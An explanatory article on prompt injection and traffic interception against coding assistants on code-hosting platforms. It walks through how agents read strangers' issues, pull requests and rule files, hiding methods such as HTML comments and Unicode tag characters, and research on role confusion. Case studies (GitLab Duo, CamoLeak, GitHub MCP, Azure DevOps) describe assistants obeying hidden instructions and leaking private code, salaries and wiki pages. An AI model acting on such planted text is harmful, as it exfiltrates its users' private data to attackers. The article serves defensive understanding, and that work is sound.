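# Prompt injection and traffic interception against coding assistants in developer platforms

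## How does an assistant inside a code-hosting platform work?

A coding assistant is software that uses a language model to answer questions about code or to write and change it. GitHub Copilot and GitLab Duo do this inside code-hosting platforms, the websites where programmers store their code and work on it together. Much of the text the assistant reads comes from strangers, who can plant instructions in it. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The model runs on remote servers, so anybody who gets between it and the assistant can read or change their messages. This is called traffic interception.

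Prompt injection and traffic interception would have achieved less against early coding assistants. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) sorts these assistants into three generations: tools that completed code in the editor (2020 to 2022), chat assistants (2022 to 2024), and the agents that followed. An agent uses tools to read files, run commands and propose changes, so an attacker who misleads it can make it take these actions, whereas a misled chatbot would only have produced a wrong answer.

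On a code-hosting platform, a repository holds a project's files and their history. An issue is a discussion thread for reporting a bug or requesting a feature. A pull request, which GitLab calls a merge request, proposes a change to the files that others can review before a maintainer accepts it. An automated workflow is a job that the platform runs in response to an event, such as a new issue. GitHub's system for these jobs is GitHub Actions, and they are most often used for continuous integration (CI), which automatically builds and tests each change. An access token is a credential that lets software act on the platform or call a model service. It is unrelated to the tokens that a language model reads, which are word fragments.

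### The forms an assistant takes

The most familiar form of assistant is a chat window on the platform's own website. According to GitLab's documentation page *Security threats in agentic systems*, the company's chat agent has the same access to projects as the person using it. The agent can also write to the platform, but the user has to approve each write action.

An agent in the editor has more direct access to the developer's own files. Copilot's "agent mode" makes its edits directly in the local development environment, according to GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*. Such an agent may also have access to much more than the code. GitLab lists the local working directory, everything the user can reach on the platform, and unrestricted network access for its editor agents. Instead of working on a laptop, a developer can use a cloud workspace such as GitHub Codespaces, where the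 agent runs its commands on a virtual machine that the developer opens in the browser or the editor.

Copilot cloud agent works in the background, without a developer at the keyboard. When someone assigns it an issue, the agent gets a temporary environment on GitHub Actions, where it explores the code, edits it and runs tests. GitHub limits a session to 59 minutes and by default restricts the agent to the repository where the task began. Assigning an issue always produces a pull request, and the agent asks for a review when it finishes, so a person sees the result but need not have watched any of the steps. GitHub also offers a more interactive route for tasks that start from a typed prompt.

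The platform's automation launches a workflow agent when an event occurs, without a person starting it. GitHub (2026) opened its version, Agentic Workflows, to public preview on 11 June 2026. A maintainer describes a job in ordinary language in a text file, and the software compiles the description into a standard Actions workflow. The suggested jobs include issue triage (sorting and labelling new reports), working out why a test run failed, and keeping documentation up to date.

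The product names do not separate these forms clearly. Copilot cloud agent can also start on a schedule or when someone opens an issue, and GitHub lists ten places, including a phone, from which a user can ask Copilot for a pull request. For security, it matters more who can start the agent and what it can reach. In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) divide the agents on GitHub by role into triage, code review, CI and coding agents, and note that all four commonly hold a GitHub access token. Many of these agents start on events that any account can trigger.

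### One request, step by step

An agent that labels new bug reports is a simple example. GitHub's *Meet the Workflows* (2026) prints one in full and calls issue triage the "hello world" of such automation. The workflow starts when someone opens or reopens an issue. Its instructions tell the agent to list unlabeled open issues, read each one's title and body, and choose one of seven labels, such as "bug" or "question". The agent then posts a comment that explains the choice to the reporter and briefly suggests how to address the issue. Its permissions only let it read issues. It can write only through two "safe outputs", which the maintainer declares in advance: adding a label from the fixed list and adding a comment.

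Underneath, a job like this is a loop between a client (the software that runs the agent) and a model service. GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections* documents the loop for Copilot in Microsoft's editor, VS Code, using a user's question about an issue:

1. The client assembles the context, meaning all the text the model receives for one answer. VS Code collects relevant files from the open project, adds information about the user and the files in use, and appends a definition of every available tool.
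2. The client sends the context to the service. The model returns either text or a tool call, a structured request such as "fetch this issue".
3. The client carries out the call. The model itself runs nothing. In this case VS Code fetches the issue through a server that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard by which assistants connect to outside tools and data.
4. The client adds the tool's output to the conversation and sends everything back to the service. The model may answer with another tool call, in which case the loop goes round again, or with a final message to the user.

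Each message in the request carries a role. In VS Code there are four of them, and the triage agent's conversation would look much like this on the same pattern:

| Role | Who or what supplies the message | In the triage example |
|---|---|---|
| System | The product's maker; this is the system prompt | General rules for the agent |
| User | The person or workflow that sets the task | "Label the new issues", with the permitted labels |
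| Assistant | The model | A tool call that requests the unlabelled issues |
| Tool | The client, from the tool's output | Titles and bodies of the issues, as strangers wrote them |

Message roles firmly separate instructions from data only in what the client sends. GitHub explains that the server combines all the messages into a single text prompt before the model processes them. The developer expects the model to treat the user's message as an instruction and the tool's output as data, but whether it does depends on its training.

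Step 3 is the natural place for a human check. A tool in VS Code can show a confirmation message before it runs, and GitHub describes these messages as the primary defence against injection. Because approving every call would be tedious, the editor allows some actions, such as reading a file, without confirmation, but tools from MCP servers always require it. GitHub's researcher also found several ways around the confirmations, which the company has since closed. The triage agent runs with no one present to approve its actions.

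### Where an attacker can stand

An outsider can attack this loop by writing content that the assistant reads or by controlling a point that the traffic passes through.

The content author usually needs only an account. For the triage agent, the attack is a bug report that includes sentences addressed to the agent. The author may put them in hidden text, which appears in the raw source the agent reads but not on the page a person sees. The sentences enter the context at step 4, in the tool message. If the model follows them, the agent might file a serious security bug under "question", or post a comment that looks like an official reply and sends the reporter to a harmful download. It might also mislabel other people's reports, because its instructions tell it to go through every unlabelled issue, so one hostile report can share a context with many honest ones. It could not close an issue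 or change the code, because neither action is among the safe outputs.

GitHub has an optional lockdown mode that hides issues from the agent if their authors lack push access, the right to change the repository. But an agent has to read strangers' bug reports to label them, and GitHub describes triage in a public repository as one of the rare cases in which a maintainer might turn lockdown off.

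An interceptor needs a more privileged position. Assistants normally protect their connections with TLS, which encrypts traffic only between two endpoints, so the interceptor has to be one of those endpoints or get the client to accept it as one. It might be a proxy server named in the client's settings, or a gateway, which is a service that receives an assistant's model requests and forwards them to a provider. Interception also has legitimate uses. For example, GitHub recommends a local proxy, entered in VS Code's settings, as the best way to see what the context contains.

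From there, an attacker against the triage agent could read the system prompt, the issues and any code the agent had looked up. The attacker could rewrite any message on its way to the model, including those with the system and user roles, which a bug report never reaches directly. On the way back, the attacker could change "bug" to "question" or swap in a different tool call, and the client would carry it out as though the model had produced it. Unlike a content author, whose planted text the model may ignore, an interceptor who forges the answer doesn't need the model to go along. The forgery can then be stopped only by whatever checks the platform enforces after the answer arrives. For example, a forged request for a label outside the list of seven should fail just as a genuine one would.

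Maloyan and Namiot rank attackers on a similar scale, from a "content injector" up to a "network attacker" who can sit in the middle of a connection. Between these they place the publisher of a malicious tool or MCP server, who counts here as another content author because the model reads the tool's description. They list interception of MCP traffic among the attacks on transport, but assume that nobody intercepts the main channel between user and agent. The link between client and model service deserves at least as much attention as the link to a tool, because it carries the whole context on every turn of the loop.

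### Injection, jailbreaks and confused deputies

Indirect prompt injection, or injection for short, means placing instructions in content that a model later reads on someone else's behalf. In a jailbreak, by contrast, the user is the attacker and tries to talk the model into output that its maker has forbidden. In its taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) defines a jailbreak as an attack by the system's primary user, and attributes indirect injection to a third party who controls a resource the model takes in, such as a document or a web page. The primary user is often the victim of an injection. For example, a maintainer who coaxed the triage agent into writing malware would be jailbreaking it, while a stranger who filed a bug report with instructions that made the agent change the labels would be injecting.

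OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, an entry in a widely used list of security risks, treats jailbreaking as one form of prompt injection and divides injection into direct and indirect. Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", objects on practical grounds to merging jailbreaking with injection. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), he argues that developers who mistake injection for jailbreaking tend to dismiss it, because they don't see a model embarrassing its vendor as their problem. The distinction is surely worth keeping for code-hosting platforms, since the project and its users are the ones who stand to lose from an issue containing injected instructions.

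The triage agent is an example of what security engineers have long called a confused deputy, a program misled into using its own privileges for someone else. The stranger has no permission to set labels in the repository, but the agent does, and the stranger's text gets the agent to set the labels the stranger wants. Nakibly and Babo describe this happening through issues, pull requests and comments, which anyone can write and the maintainers' own agents read. By contrast, maintainers write a repository's README, its introductory file, and visitors' agents read it, so an attack there requires a maintainer willing to harm the project's own users.

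Programmers can fix a classical confused deputy, but David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, doubts that they can fix this one. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article from December 2025, he calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises designers to limit the damage instead of counting on a fix. He passes on a simple rule, from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. This rule is too strict for the triage agent to do its job, because a stranger cannot label issues, so an agent reading a stranger's report could not label it either. GitHub's short list of permitted labels is a compromise that lets the agent keep a small privilege the stranger lacks.

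How much an injection can cost depends on what the agent can combine. GitLab warns of a "lethal trifecta" with these elements:

- access to sensitive systems, where the agent can read private data or modify things
- exposure to untrusted content, such as issue descriptions, merge requests and code comments
- autonomous action without approval, which includes sending data out and doing damage on the platform

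The phrase comes from Willison, whose third element is narrower than GitLab's. He means the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry stolen data, whether or not a human approves it. The comparison table on GitLab's page still labels the row "external communication", although the text on that page defines it differently. An agent that reads private files and posts comments only after a person clicks "approve" completes the combination under Willison's definition, because a comment can carry data out, but not under GitLab's, provided the person reads the comment before clicking. GitLab's wording has the advantage of covering sabotage as well as theft.

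An assistant on a code-hosting platform can leak private data through the platform's ordinary features. In one of GitLab's worked examples, an attacker hides instructions in a merge request to a public project. When a developer asks the agent in the editor to review the merge request, the agent follows those instructions, fetches a private key from the developer's machine, and posts it in the review, where the attacker reads it. Moving private data to a place the attacker can read is called exfiltration, and here it requires no connection to a server the attacker controls.

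The triage agent in a public repository has two of the three parts. It reads strangers' text and posts comments without anyone's approval. It has little access to the third part, private data, especially since GitHub by default runs workflow agents in containers behind a firewall, with read-only access tokens. If a read-only token also gave the agent access to the organisation's private repositories, the agent would have all three.

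## Why can text in an issue or a file steer the assistant?

An injection works because the server merges the client's messages into one stream of text, where nothing reliably separates instructions from data. Only short tags still indicate the message roles, by showing where the user's message or a tool's output begins. Companies train their models to give the system prompt priority over the user's message and to treat tool output as information, never as instructions. Nothing outside the model enforces these priorities, whereas an operating system can block a program's access to a file no matter what the program attempts.

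### How a model judges who is speaking

Models seem to infer the source of a text largely from how it sounds. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, studied this with "role probes", simple classifiers that use a model's internal activity to estimate which role the model assigns to each fragment of text. They trained the probes on ordinary web text, with the same passages wrapped in each of five tags: system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool. Because the words were identical across tags, a probe could learn only how the tag affects the model's internal state.

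They then put users' messages from 200 real conversations inside tool tags. An injected command in an issue reaches the model in much the same way, written like a request but labelled as data. Despite the tags, across four models, the probes gave these messages an average probability of 76–88% of being user text and never more than 20% of being tool output. In a short conversation about gardening, the probes recognised the model's own reasoning about equally well with the correct tags (85%), with no tags (83%) and with everything wrongly tagged as the user's (85%).

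An attacker can also claim to be the user. Ye and colleagues wrapped one command to steal a file in 212 different framings, some of which stated that the text came from the user. They hid these in web pages and had an agent summarise the pages 1,000 times. The agent obeyed 2% of the time in the group where the probes rated the command least user-like, and 70% of the time in the group rated most user-like. The command never changed, so the agent's ability to spot a dangerous request cannot explain the difference. A framing that sounds like the user might still work for some other reason. The probes also covered only open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, and larger models may behave differently.

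Models do resist many plain injections. In a separate test with an agent that could run commands, a standard injection in a web page succeeded 0–2% of the time on every model but one, where it succeeded 26% of the time. When the researchers added text forged to look like the model's own private reasoning, the success rate rose to 56–70%. They conclude that the models had memorised familiar attacks without learning to tell who is speaking. On that view, a model's good record against known injections is weak evidence of how it will handle a new one.

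### When outside text arrives as the user's own words

The tool tag gives limited protection, and some software loses even that by placing outside text in the user's turn. *LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026) tested OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent with access to email, chat and files. OpenClaw passed group-chat messages to the model under the user role and emails as tool results. Injection through group chat succeeded with all five models tested, while success over the full set of 169 attacks ranged from 10.7% to 29.6%, depending on the model. The role may not explain the whole difference, because the group-chat attackers also addressed the agent directly, while the attacks in emails and files used other techniques.

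*When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) has a closer comparison, from systems that draft compliance documents. Injections succeeded 73.2% of the time when the attacker appended them to the prompt, but most (57.0%) still succeeded when they were in the source document instead.

In agent mode, Copilot Chat version 0.28.0 added the names of the files in the open folder to the user's prompt, so an attacker could write an instruction as a file name. The security company Tenable tested this in 2025 and described it in an advisory, *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename*. In Tenable's demonstration, the file name directed Copilot to the file's contents, which directed it to run a script in the same folder. Once the developer opened the folder and typed any message, even "hello", Copilot ran the script, which sent a system file to an outside server.

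The attack did not work every time, and some steps needed the developer's approval. Tenable points out that developers may approve actions quickly without fully understanding them, and that running a setup script is a plausible step in many projects. The client had "escaped" the file name, marking special characters so that software would treat them as plain text, but the name still reached the model. Escaping stops many older kinds of injection because a database or a command line follows fixed rules about which characters begin a command. A language model can read the sentence in the file name and act on it whether or not it has been escaped. Microsoft declined to issue a fix and pointed to Workspace Trust, the VS Code feature that lets developers say whether they trust a folder.

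A workflow agent has the same weakness if the workflow's author inserts the issue's title and body into the prompt. Even a perfect boundary between instructions and data would not be enough to protect a coding agent that implements feature requests, because the stranger's text is the agent's task. Nakibly and Babo describe a small Discord game whose bot files players' requests as issues for the owner's coding agent. One request for a new command included hidden text asking the agent to award the requester a million points and keep this secret during review. The agent was supposed to do what the issue asked, so it would have needed to judge which parts of the request the owner would have wanted.

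### Who writes each text, and whose agent reads it

Where an attacker places a prompt injection depends on who can write there and whose agent will read it. This table's rows for READMEs, issues, pull requests and comments draw on Nakibly and Babo. The other rows follow from who can change a repository's contents and who works with them.

| Text | Who can write it | Whose agent usually reads it |
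|---|---|---|
| Issue titles and bodies | Any account | The maintainers' triage and coding agents |
| Pull request titles and bodies | Any contributor | The maintainers' review and CI agents |
| Comments on issues and pull requests | Anyone who can see the repository and comment | The maintainers' agents, and those of contributors following the thread |
| Commit messages (the notes attached to each saved change) | The author of the change | Agents that review the change or search the project's history |
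| Comments in source code | Maintainers, and contributors whose changes they accept | The agents of anyone who works on the code |
| README | Maintainers | Visitors' agents |
| Rule files | Maintainers | The agents of anyone who opens the project |
| File names | Whoever adds the file | The agents of anyone who opens the folder |

These distinctions are less clear in a pull request, where an outsider can change the README, edit a rule file or add a file with a strange name. The first agent to read the changes is probably the maintainers' own review agent. If the maintainers accept them, every visitor's agent receives the outsider's text with the project's authority behind it.

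Rule files are the most direct route, because the client loads them as instructions. They have names like AGENTS.md or copilot-instructions.md and hold a project's guidance for coding agents, such as which style to follow or how to run the tests. *Beyond the Payload* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes how a coding agent builds its opening prompt from the system prompt, then the rules, then the developer's request. An attacker who controls a rule file therefore doesn't have to make data look like an instruction. This may help explain why attacks through rule files have succeeded up to 84% of the time in the research that Nakibly and Babo cite.

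Maloyan and Namiot add two places that developers seldom read closely: package manifests, which list a project's dependencies and build settings, and outside documentation that an agent looks up while it works. An attacker who plants text in an outside page needs no access to the project, but the agent has to look up that page.

An issue or pull request can contain text that its poster did not write. GitHub copies a project's template into each new item, including any guidance the maintainers hid in it. When Nakibly and Babo searched GitHub for hidden text aimed at agents, 60% of the items that remained after their automatic classifiers had filtered the results consisted entirely of such template text. A maintainer who puts "AI agents must not edit this part" in a template is addressing the contributor's agent, which fills in the form. The maintainers' own agents later read the same sentence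 in the contributor's pull request, where it looks like an outsider's instruction.

### What a person sees and what the agent receives

People and agents often read different versions of the same issue. GitHub stores issues, comments and READMEs as Markdown, a plain-text format with simple marks for headings and links, and displays them as formatted pages. Most agents receive the raw Markdown. In July 2026 someone opened what looked like an ordinary crash report in the repository of Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent. The raw text also contained instructions for the project's own deduplication agent, which looks for repeated reports. According to Nakibly and Babo, the issue's author told the agent to copy the workflow's access token to a place from which a later step could leak it.

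The author had put the passage in an HTML comment, a note in a page's source that browsers do not show. GitHub hides these comments on the page but leaves them in the raw text. They need no special characters, and they rarely look suspicious because maintainers use them for guidance in templates and bots use them to store information. Nearly all the hidden text for agents that Nakibly and Babo found was in HTML comments. A comment inside a code block does appear on the page, since GitHub displays code exactly as typed.

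Invisible characters can hide text from a reader even in places that show the source. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, includes a block of "tag" characters that can spell out an English message invisibly. Writers can also encode data in zero-width characters, or use direction controls to display a line in a different order from how it is stored. In one repository's README, Nakibly and Babo decoded a request in tag characters for "LLMs, especially copilot" to praise every commit by a named contributor.

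GitHub displays mathematical formulas written in LaTeX, a typesetting language, so an author can also hide text against a white background by putting it in a white formula. A reader using GitHub's dark theme would presumably see it.

Styling is the only one of these techniques that GitHub strips from the page. CSS, the language that controls how web pages look, can shrink text to nothing or hide a whole element. According to Nakibly and Babo, github.com removes such inline styles, so the text becomes visible there. Package registries, documentation sites and previews in code editors may keep the styles when they display the same README, which leaves the text hidden. Removing the styles helps only human readers, because an agent that reads the raw file receives the whole text either way.

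Hidden text can have legitimate uses, so it is harder for an agent to treat it all as suspicious. Some projects coordinate their agents through HTML comments in issue threads, for example to record that one agent has claimed a task. Anyone who can comment can write the same marker, and an agent that doesn't check the author can't tell whether it came from another of the project's agents or from an outsider.

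An injection doesn't need to be hidden either. Nakibly and Babo cite demonstrations in which researchers extracted credentials from three companies' agents using only pull request titles and issue comments. Maintainers can see a title, but a workflow agent can act on it before any of them has looked. Stripping hidden text from the agent's input would not remove such a title.

### How much the developer's wording matters

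An attacker who injects text does not control what the developer has asked the agent to do when it reads that text. Zhu and colleagues measured how much the wording of the developer's request matters. They planted code in build and test files, and the code sent a system file to a mock server if the agent ran it. Their results therefore concern how agents handle a poisoned repository, and apply only by analogy to agents that follow instructions injected as text.

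The experiment used 20 popular repositories and four tasks: installing the project, running its tests, fixing a reported bug and adding a requested feature. To find realistic wordings, the researchers collected 1,296 prompts from social-media screenshots, kept 635 and sorted them into 15 styles. After a trial run, they chose three styles whose results clearly differed from a plain baseline request's. One was chatty and vague, one was terse, and one was vague and full of typos. A language model then rewrote each request in these styles, with instructions to keep the task the same.

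The main test consisted of 1,920 runs of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, using GPT-5.4. The researchers tested each wording on the same tasks, with the same two ways of planting the code and the same three configurations of rules. The agent worked without human approval. The attack succeeded in 25.8% of runs with the baseline wording, 21.1% with the chatty one, 20.5% with the terse one and 26.5% with the typing errors. After adjusting for the task and the rules, only the terse wording differed from the baseline by more than chance would readily explain. The researchers had picked styles that stood out in a trial, so randomly chosen wordings would probably have changed the rates even less.

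Further runs with other agents and models, all without added rules, gave a similar picture:

| Wording of the request | Codex, GPT-5.4 | Codex, GPT-5.5 | OpenCode, GPT-5.4 | Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 24.2% | 25.6% | 7.5% | 5.9% |
| Chatty and vague | 20.6% | 21.2% | 8.2% | 6.5% |
| Terse | 19.4% | 19.4% | 6.3% | 5.9% |
| Vague, with typing errors | 26.2% | 25.6% | 8.8% | 7.9% |

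The choice of agent mattered more than the wording. GPT-5.4 ran the planted code about three times as often in Codex as in OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, so the risk depends on the software around the model as well as the model itself.

The task had the largest effect on whether the attack succeeded. In the main test, the attack succeeded in 8.6% of runs when Codex was fixing a bug and in 45.5% when it was running tests. The planted code was in a test file in both cases, but running tests means executing such files, while an agent fixing a bug may run only a few of them. Codex also warned the user less often when running tests than when installing a project (11.3% versus 35.7% of the runs without added rules in which it had read the poisoned file). Part of that gap may be due to the code's location, since it was in a configuration file for the installation task.

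Zhu and colleagues give two conflicting explanations for the lower rate with terse requests. They suggest that the agent explores the project more thoroughly and so discovers the poisoned files, but they also argue that it does less work. Their evidence favours the second explanation. The agent read the poisoned file about as often with either wording, and in the case they examined closely, the terse request led to two test commands instead of six and the agent never reached the planted code. If the agent is safer only because it tests less, a developer would gain little from writing terse prompts as a precaution. Security directives in the rules did not help much either. Compared with no rules, they raised the share of runs with a warning from 10.5% to 14.8%, but the attack still succeeded about 22% of the time, often because the warning came too late.

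A test with a single wording would therefore have given roughly the right average for each agent and still shown Codex to be more vulnerable than Claude Code, but it would have been less reliable for any one task. For example, when Codex installed projects without added rules, the attack succeeded in 17.5% of runs with the terse wording and 37.5% with the wording that had typing errors, although each figure is based on only 40 runs.

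Testing only one wording of the attack is probably a more serious mistake. In the experiment by Ye and colleagues, the attack's success rate ranged from 2% to 70% when only the framing of the injected command changed. Testers who try one injected text may learn only whether the model recognises that text, while an attacker can keep rewriting it until it works.

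## How have chat assistants been made to leak private code?

An attacker who finds wording that a chat assistant will obey can use it to steal private code, because the assistant can usually read whatever its user can. In 2025 and 2026, researchers demonstrated such leaks with GitLab Duo, GitHub Copilot Chat, and agents connected through MCP to GitHub or Azure DevOps, Microsoft's platform for hosting code and managing projects. None of the researchers reported a real victim.

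Duo and Copilot Chat leaked data when a browser loaded images in their answers. When an answer includes an image, the browser requests it from the address in the answer without asking the user. That address can contain other text, such as private code, and whoever runs the server can read it in the request. An assistant that cannot send anything over the network itself can therefore still leak data if it can put an image in its answer.

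### GitLab Duo: code in the address of an image

Legit Security's *Remote Prompt Injection in GitLab Duo Leads to Source Code Theft*, published in May 2025, describes the company's own attack on Duo. The researchers first tested where Duo would take instructions from by planting text in the descriptions and comments of merge requests and issues, in commit messages and in source code. Duo responded to the text in all of these places. It drew on everything on the page to produce its answers, including text written by outsiders. The researchers then made the planted text harder to spot with invisible characters, encoding and white formulas, and Duo still read it.

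In the full attack, the victim only had to ask an ordinary question:

1. The attacker opens a merge request in a public project and hides instructions in its source code.
2. A developer who also works on a private project asks Duo about the file.
3. Duo follows the hidden instructions and looks up a merge request in the private project. It can do this because it has the developer's permissions, and the developer doesn't need to have that merge request open.
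4. Duo encodes the private code changes and puts them in the address of an image in its answer.
5. The developer's browser tries to load the image and so sends the code to the attacker's server.

GitLab did not intend Duo's answers to contain working HTML, but the page converted each answer to HTML line by line as it arrived. It could therefore treat a tag as real formatting before it was clear whether the tag belonged to something harmless, such as a code sample. GitLab also ran the answers through DOMPurify, a widely used library that removes dangerous HTML, such as scripts that could take over the page, but by default keeps images, forms and links. That default is reasonable on most websites, where an image can reveal only what its author already knew, but Duo could write an image after reading private code.

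Legit Security argues that the same method would also have leaked confidential issues, including reports of unfixed vulnerabilities. Its researchers also got Duo to recommend a malicious package and to present a malicious merge request and a dangerous link as safe. These attacks work without any private data if a developer trusts Duo's answer.

Legit Security reported its findings to GitLab on 12 February 2025. GitLab responded by stopping Duo from displaying elements such as images and forms that point to domains outside gitlab.com. GitLab also said it had fixed the prompt injection, but the display change is the only fix Legit Security describes. That change blocks the route the researchers used to extract code, but it does not stop Duo from processing a stranger's text and the user's private code in the same context.

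A later flaw suggests that hidden prompts remained a problem at GitLab. An attacker with an account could have leaked sensitive information from confidential issues by hiding prompts in merge request comments, according to MITRE's *Improper Neutralization of Special Elements used in a Command ('Command Injection')* (2025), an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. GitLab had fixed the flaw by November 2025, in versions 18.3.6, 18.4.4 and 18.5.2. The US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation but judged that an attacker could automate the attack, according to an assessment reproduced in GCVE (2025), another vulnerability database.

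### CamoLeak: data in a sequence of permitted requests

GitHub already had a defence that should have stopped the attack on Duo from working against Copilot. Its website sends the browser a content security policy, which lists where a page may load images and other material from. The policy excludes servers that GitHub doesn't own, so the browser would refuse to request an image from an attacker's server.

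The policy would also break the many READMEs that show images from other sites, so GitHub fetches those images through its own proxy server, Camo. When GitHub processes a Markdown file, it replaces each outside image's address with a Camo address that includes a cryptographic signature. When a browser requests the image, Camo checks the signature and fetches the original only if the signature is GitHub's.

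This arrangement should prevent leaks because an image's address must be signed before the browser requests it. A misled assistant that has just read a secret could write an outside address containing it, but it cannot sign that address, so Camo would not fetch the image. The attacker can get addresses signed in advance, but does not yet know the secret.

Legit Security's *CamoLeak*, published in October 2025, describes a way around this. Camo checks each request separately. A valid signature shows that GitHub approved the address, but not why the browser is requesting that image now or which images it requested before. If the attacker can tell the approved requests apart when they arrive, they can work out stolen data from which images are requested and in what order, even though no single address contains any of that data.

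A researcher at the company had found the vulnerability in June 2025. The researcher hid instructions for Copilot in an HTML comment in a pull request's description. GitHub's usual notification to the repository's owner did not show the hidden text. When a different user opened the pull request and asked Copilot to explain it, Copilot followed the instructions with that user's permissions.

An early version of the attack put private data in a link that the victim had to click. Using Camo, the researcher extracted the description of an undisclosed vulnerability from an issue in a private project without needing a click. In another test, Copilot searched the victim's entire codebase for a keyword associated with cloud-service credentials and leaked what it found.

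By 14 August 2025, GitHub had disabled all images in Copilot Chat. This blunt fix avoids the difficult task of deciding which sequences of image requests are suspicious, and a coding assistant can do most of its work without images. Disabling them would not by itself stop Copilot from following hidden instructions, recommending a bad package or offering a link for the user to click.

GitLab's fix allows or blocks images in Duo's answers by domain, much as GitHub's policy did. CamoLeak shows that such a rule fails if any server on a permitted domain passes requests to outsiders in a form they can learn from. Legit Security did not report such a relay at GitLab.

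### The GitHub MCP case: private data in a public pull request

An agent connected through MCP can leak data without an image, because its tools can write to the platform. Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner demonstrated this with GitHub's official MCP server in Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025). They set up a GitHub account with a public repository and several private ones, then connected the account to Claude Desktop, Anthropic's chat application.

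The researchers planted an issue in the public repository, where any account could open one. The issue, which Willison quotes in *GitHub MCP Exploited*, praised the project and complained that its author was not widely recognised. The repository's owner then asked Claude to look at the open issues. Claude 4 Opus, then a new model, read the planted issue, collected information from the owner's private repositories and published it in a pull request to the public one. The pull request revealed the name of a private project, the owner's salary and their plan to move to South America.

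Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, so the leak also depended on whether the owner approved the calls. According to DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP*, developers can avoid the attack by checking the agent's actions carefully, but the researchers suspect that many choose "always allow" instead. Duo and Copilot Chat users had no comparable chance to intervene, because browsers load images without asking for approval.

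Milanta and Beurer-Kellner attribute the leak to the order in which the agent used its tools after reading a stranger's text, not to a flaw in the server's code. Each tool worked as intended. They conclude that GitHub alone cannot solve the problem by changing the server. They recommend limiting an agent to one repository per session, so that after reading the public repository's issues it could not open a private one. Invariant Labs offers software that enforces such rules, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the rule would clearly have blocked this leak whoever enforced it.

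GitHub later changed the server in ways that make the attack harder. In August, GitHub (2025) announced that the hosted version would scan what agents send to tools in public repositories and, by default, block the call if it detected a secret such as a password or access token. Users can override the block unless they have opted out of this protection for their account. The scan catches only data that looks like a credential, so a salary, a plan to emigrate, and most private source code would still get through.

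In December, GitHub (2025) began cleaning up content by default to protect against injection. It also added lockdown mode, which would have hidden the planted issue from Claude because the issue's author lacked push access. Lockdown mode depends on the server's record of who has that access, and Docker Scout's *CVE-2026-48529* documents a flaw in how the server stored it. The server could save one user's view of a repository and reuse it for another user with different access, so an untrusted contributor's text could still reach the model in lockdown mode. If the first user's access token expired, the checks failed for everybody until someone restarted the server.

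### The Azure DevOps case: a missing guardrail

In July 2026, Manifold Security described a similar leak through Microsoft's MCP server for Azure DevOps. According to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Azure DevOps MCP Flaw Lets Hidden PR Comments Hijack AI Review* (2026), the attacker in Manifold's test could contribute to one project but not read another. The attacker opened a normal-looking pull request with instructions in an HTML comment. Azure DevOps hides such comments on the page, as GitHub does, but the MCP server passed this one to the agent.

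When a reviewer asked an agent to review the pull request, the agent started an automated job in the other project, read a confidential wiki page there and posted it as a comment on the pull request, where the attacker could read it. Manifold got the same result with GitHub's Copilot CLI and Anthropic's Claude Code. Manifold says an attacker could also reach source code and stored secrets this way, since the agent has all of the reviewer's permissions.

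Microsoft had already given the server a partial defence called "spotlighting", which wraps outside text in markers so that the model can tell it apart from instructions. The server applied it to wiki pages and build logs, but the tool that fetches a pull request returned the description without markers, even though a description is an obvious place for an attacker to put instructions. Because each tool has to apply the markers separately, developers can easily miss a tool as they add more. Spotlighting does not stop every injection, so it might not have prevented the leak.

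The attack has stricter requirements than the one on GitHub's server. As Microsoft pointed out, the attacker needs write access to a project, and a second person has to use an AI tool on the attacker's text. A contractor or junior colleague is therefore a more likely attacker than a stranger. Manifold notes that reviewers often have more access than the people whose work they review, so the gap in permissions that the attack exploits is common. Manifold's test let the agent use tools without approval. A reviewer who had to approve each tool call might have noticed the agent starting a job in an unrelated project during a code review.

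Microsoft called the behaviour "a known class of AI risk" and advised customers to limit access to projects and to review changes before asking an AI tool to act on them. Reviewing changes doesn't help much against text that the page hides from the reviewer. On 21 July, The Hacker News found that the server's current source code still lacked the markers and that Microsoft had released no fix.

Manifold tested only the version of the server that runs on the developer's own machine. It told The Hacker News that the cause is in the server's code, not in how the agent connects to it. If so, the version Microsoft hosts would have the same weakness, but nobody has reported testing it. This matters more since August, when Microsoft (2026) recommended the hosted version over the local one wherever possible.

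### Which part of the attack each fix removed

All four leaks had the three parts of Willison's "lethal trifecta". The vendors mostly worked on the third, the way out:

| Case | Outsider's text | Private data within reach | Way out | What the vendor changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitLab Duo | Hidden in a merge request's source code | Everything the user could open | An image request to the attacker's server | Blocked the way out through images and forms on outside domains |
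| CamoLeak | Hidden in a pull request description | The user's private repositories | A sequence of image requests through Camo | Removed images from chat answers |
| GitHub MCP | An issue in a public repository | The account's private repositories | A public pull request | Narrowed the way out for credentials; added an option to exclude outsiders' text |
| Azure DevOps MCP | Hidden in a pull request description | Other projects open to the reviewer | A comment on the pull request | Nothing by 21 July 2026 |

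Leaks were easier to block in the chat assistants than in MCP agents, because GitLab and GitHub control how their own websites display an answer and lost little by restricting images. An MCP agent leaks data through comments and pull requests, which the vendor cannot simply remove because developers want the agent to write them. The vendor can, however, give the agent fewer tools for a particular task. The Hacker News recommends leaving wiki access, automated jobs and comment posting out of a code-review agent's tools if the review doesn't need them.

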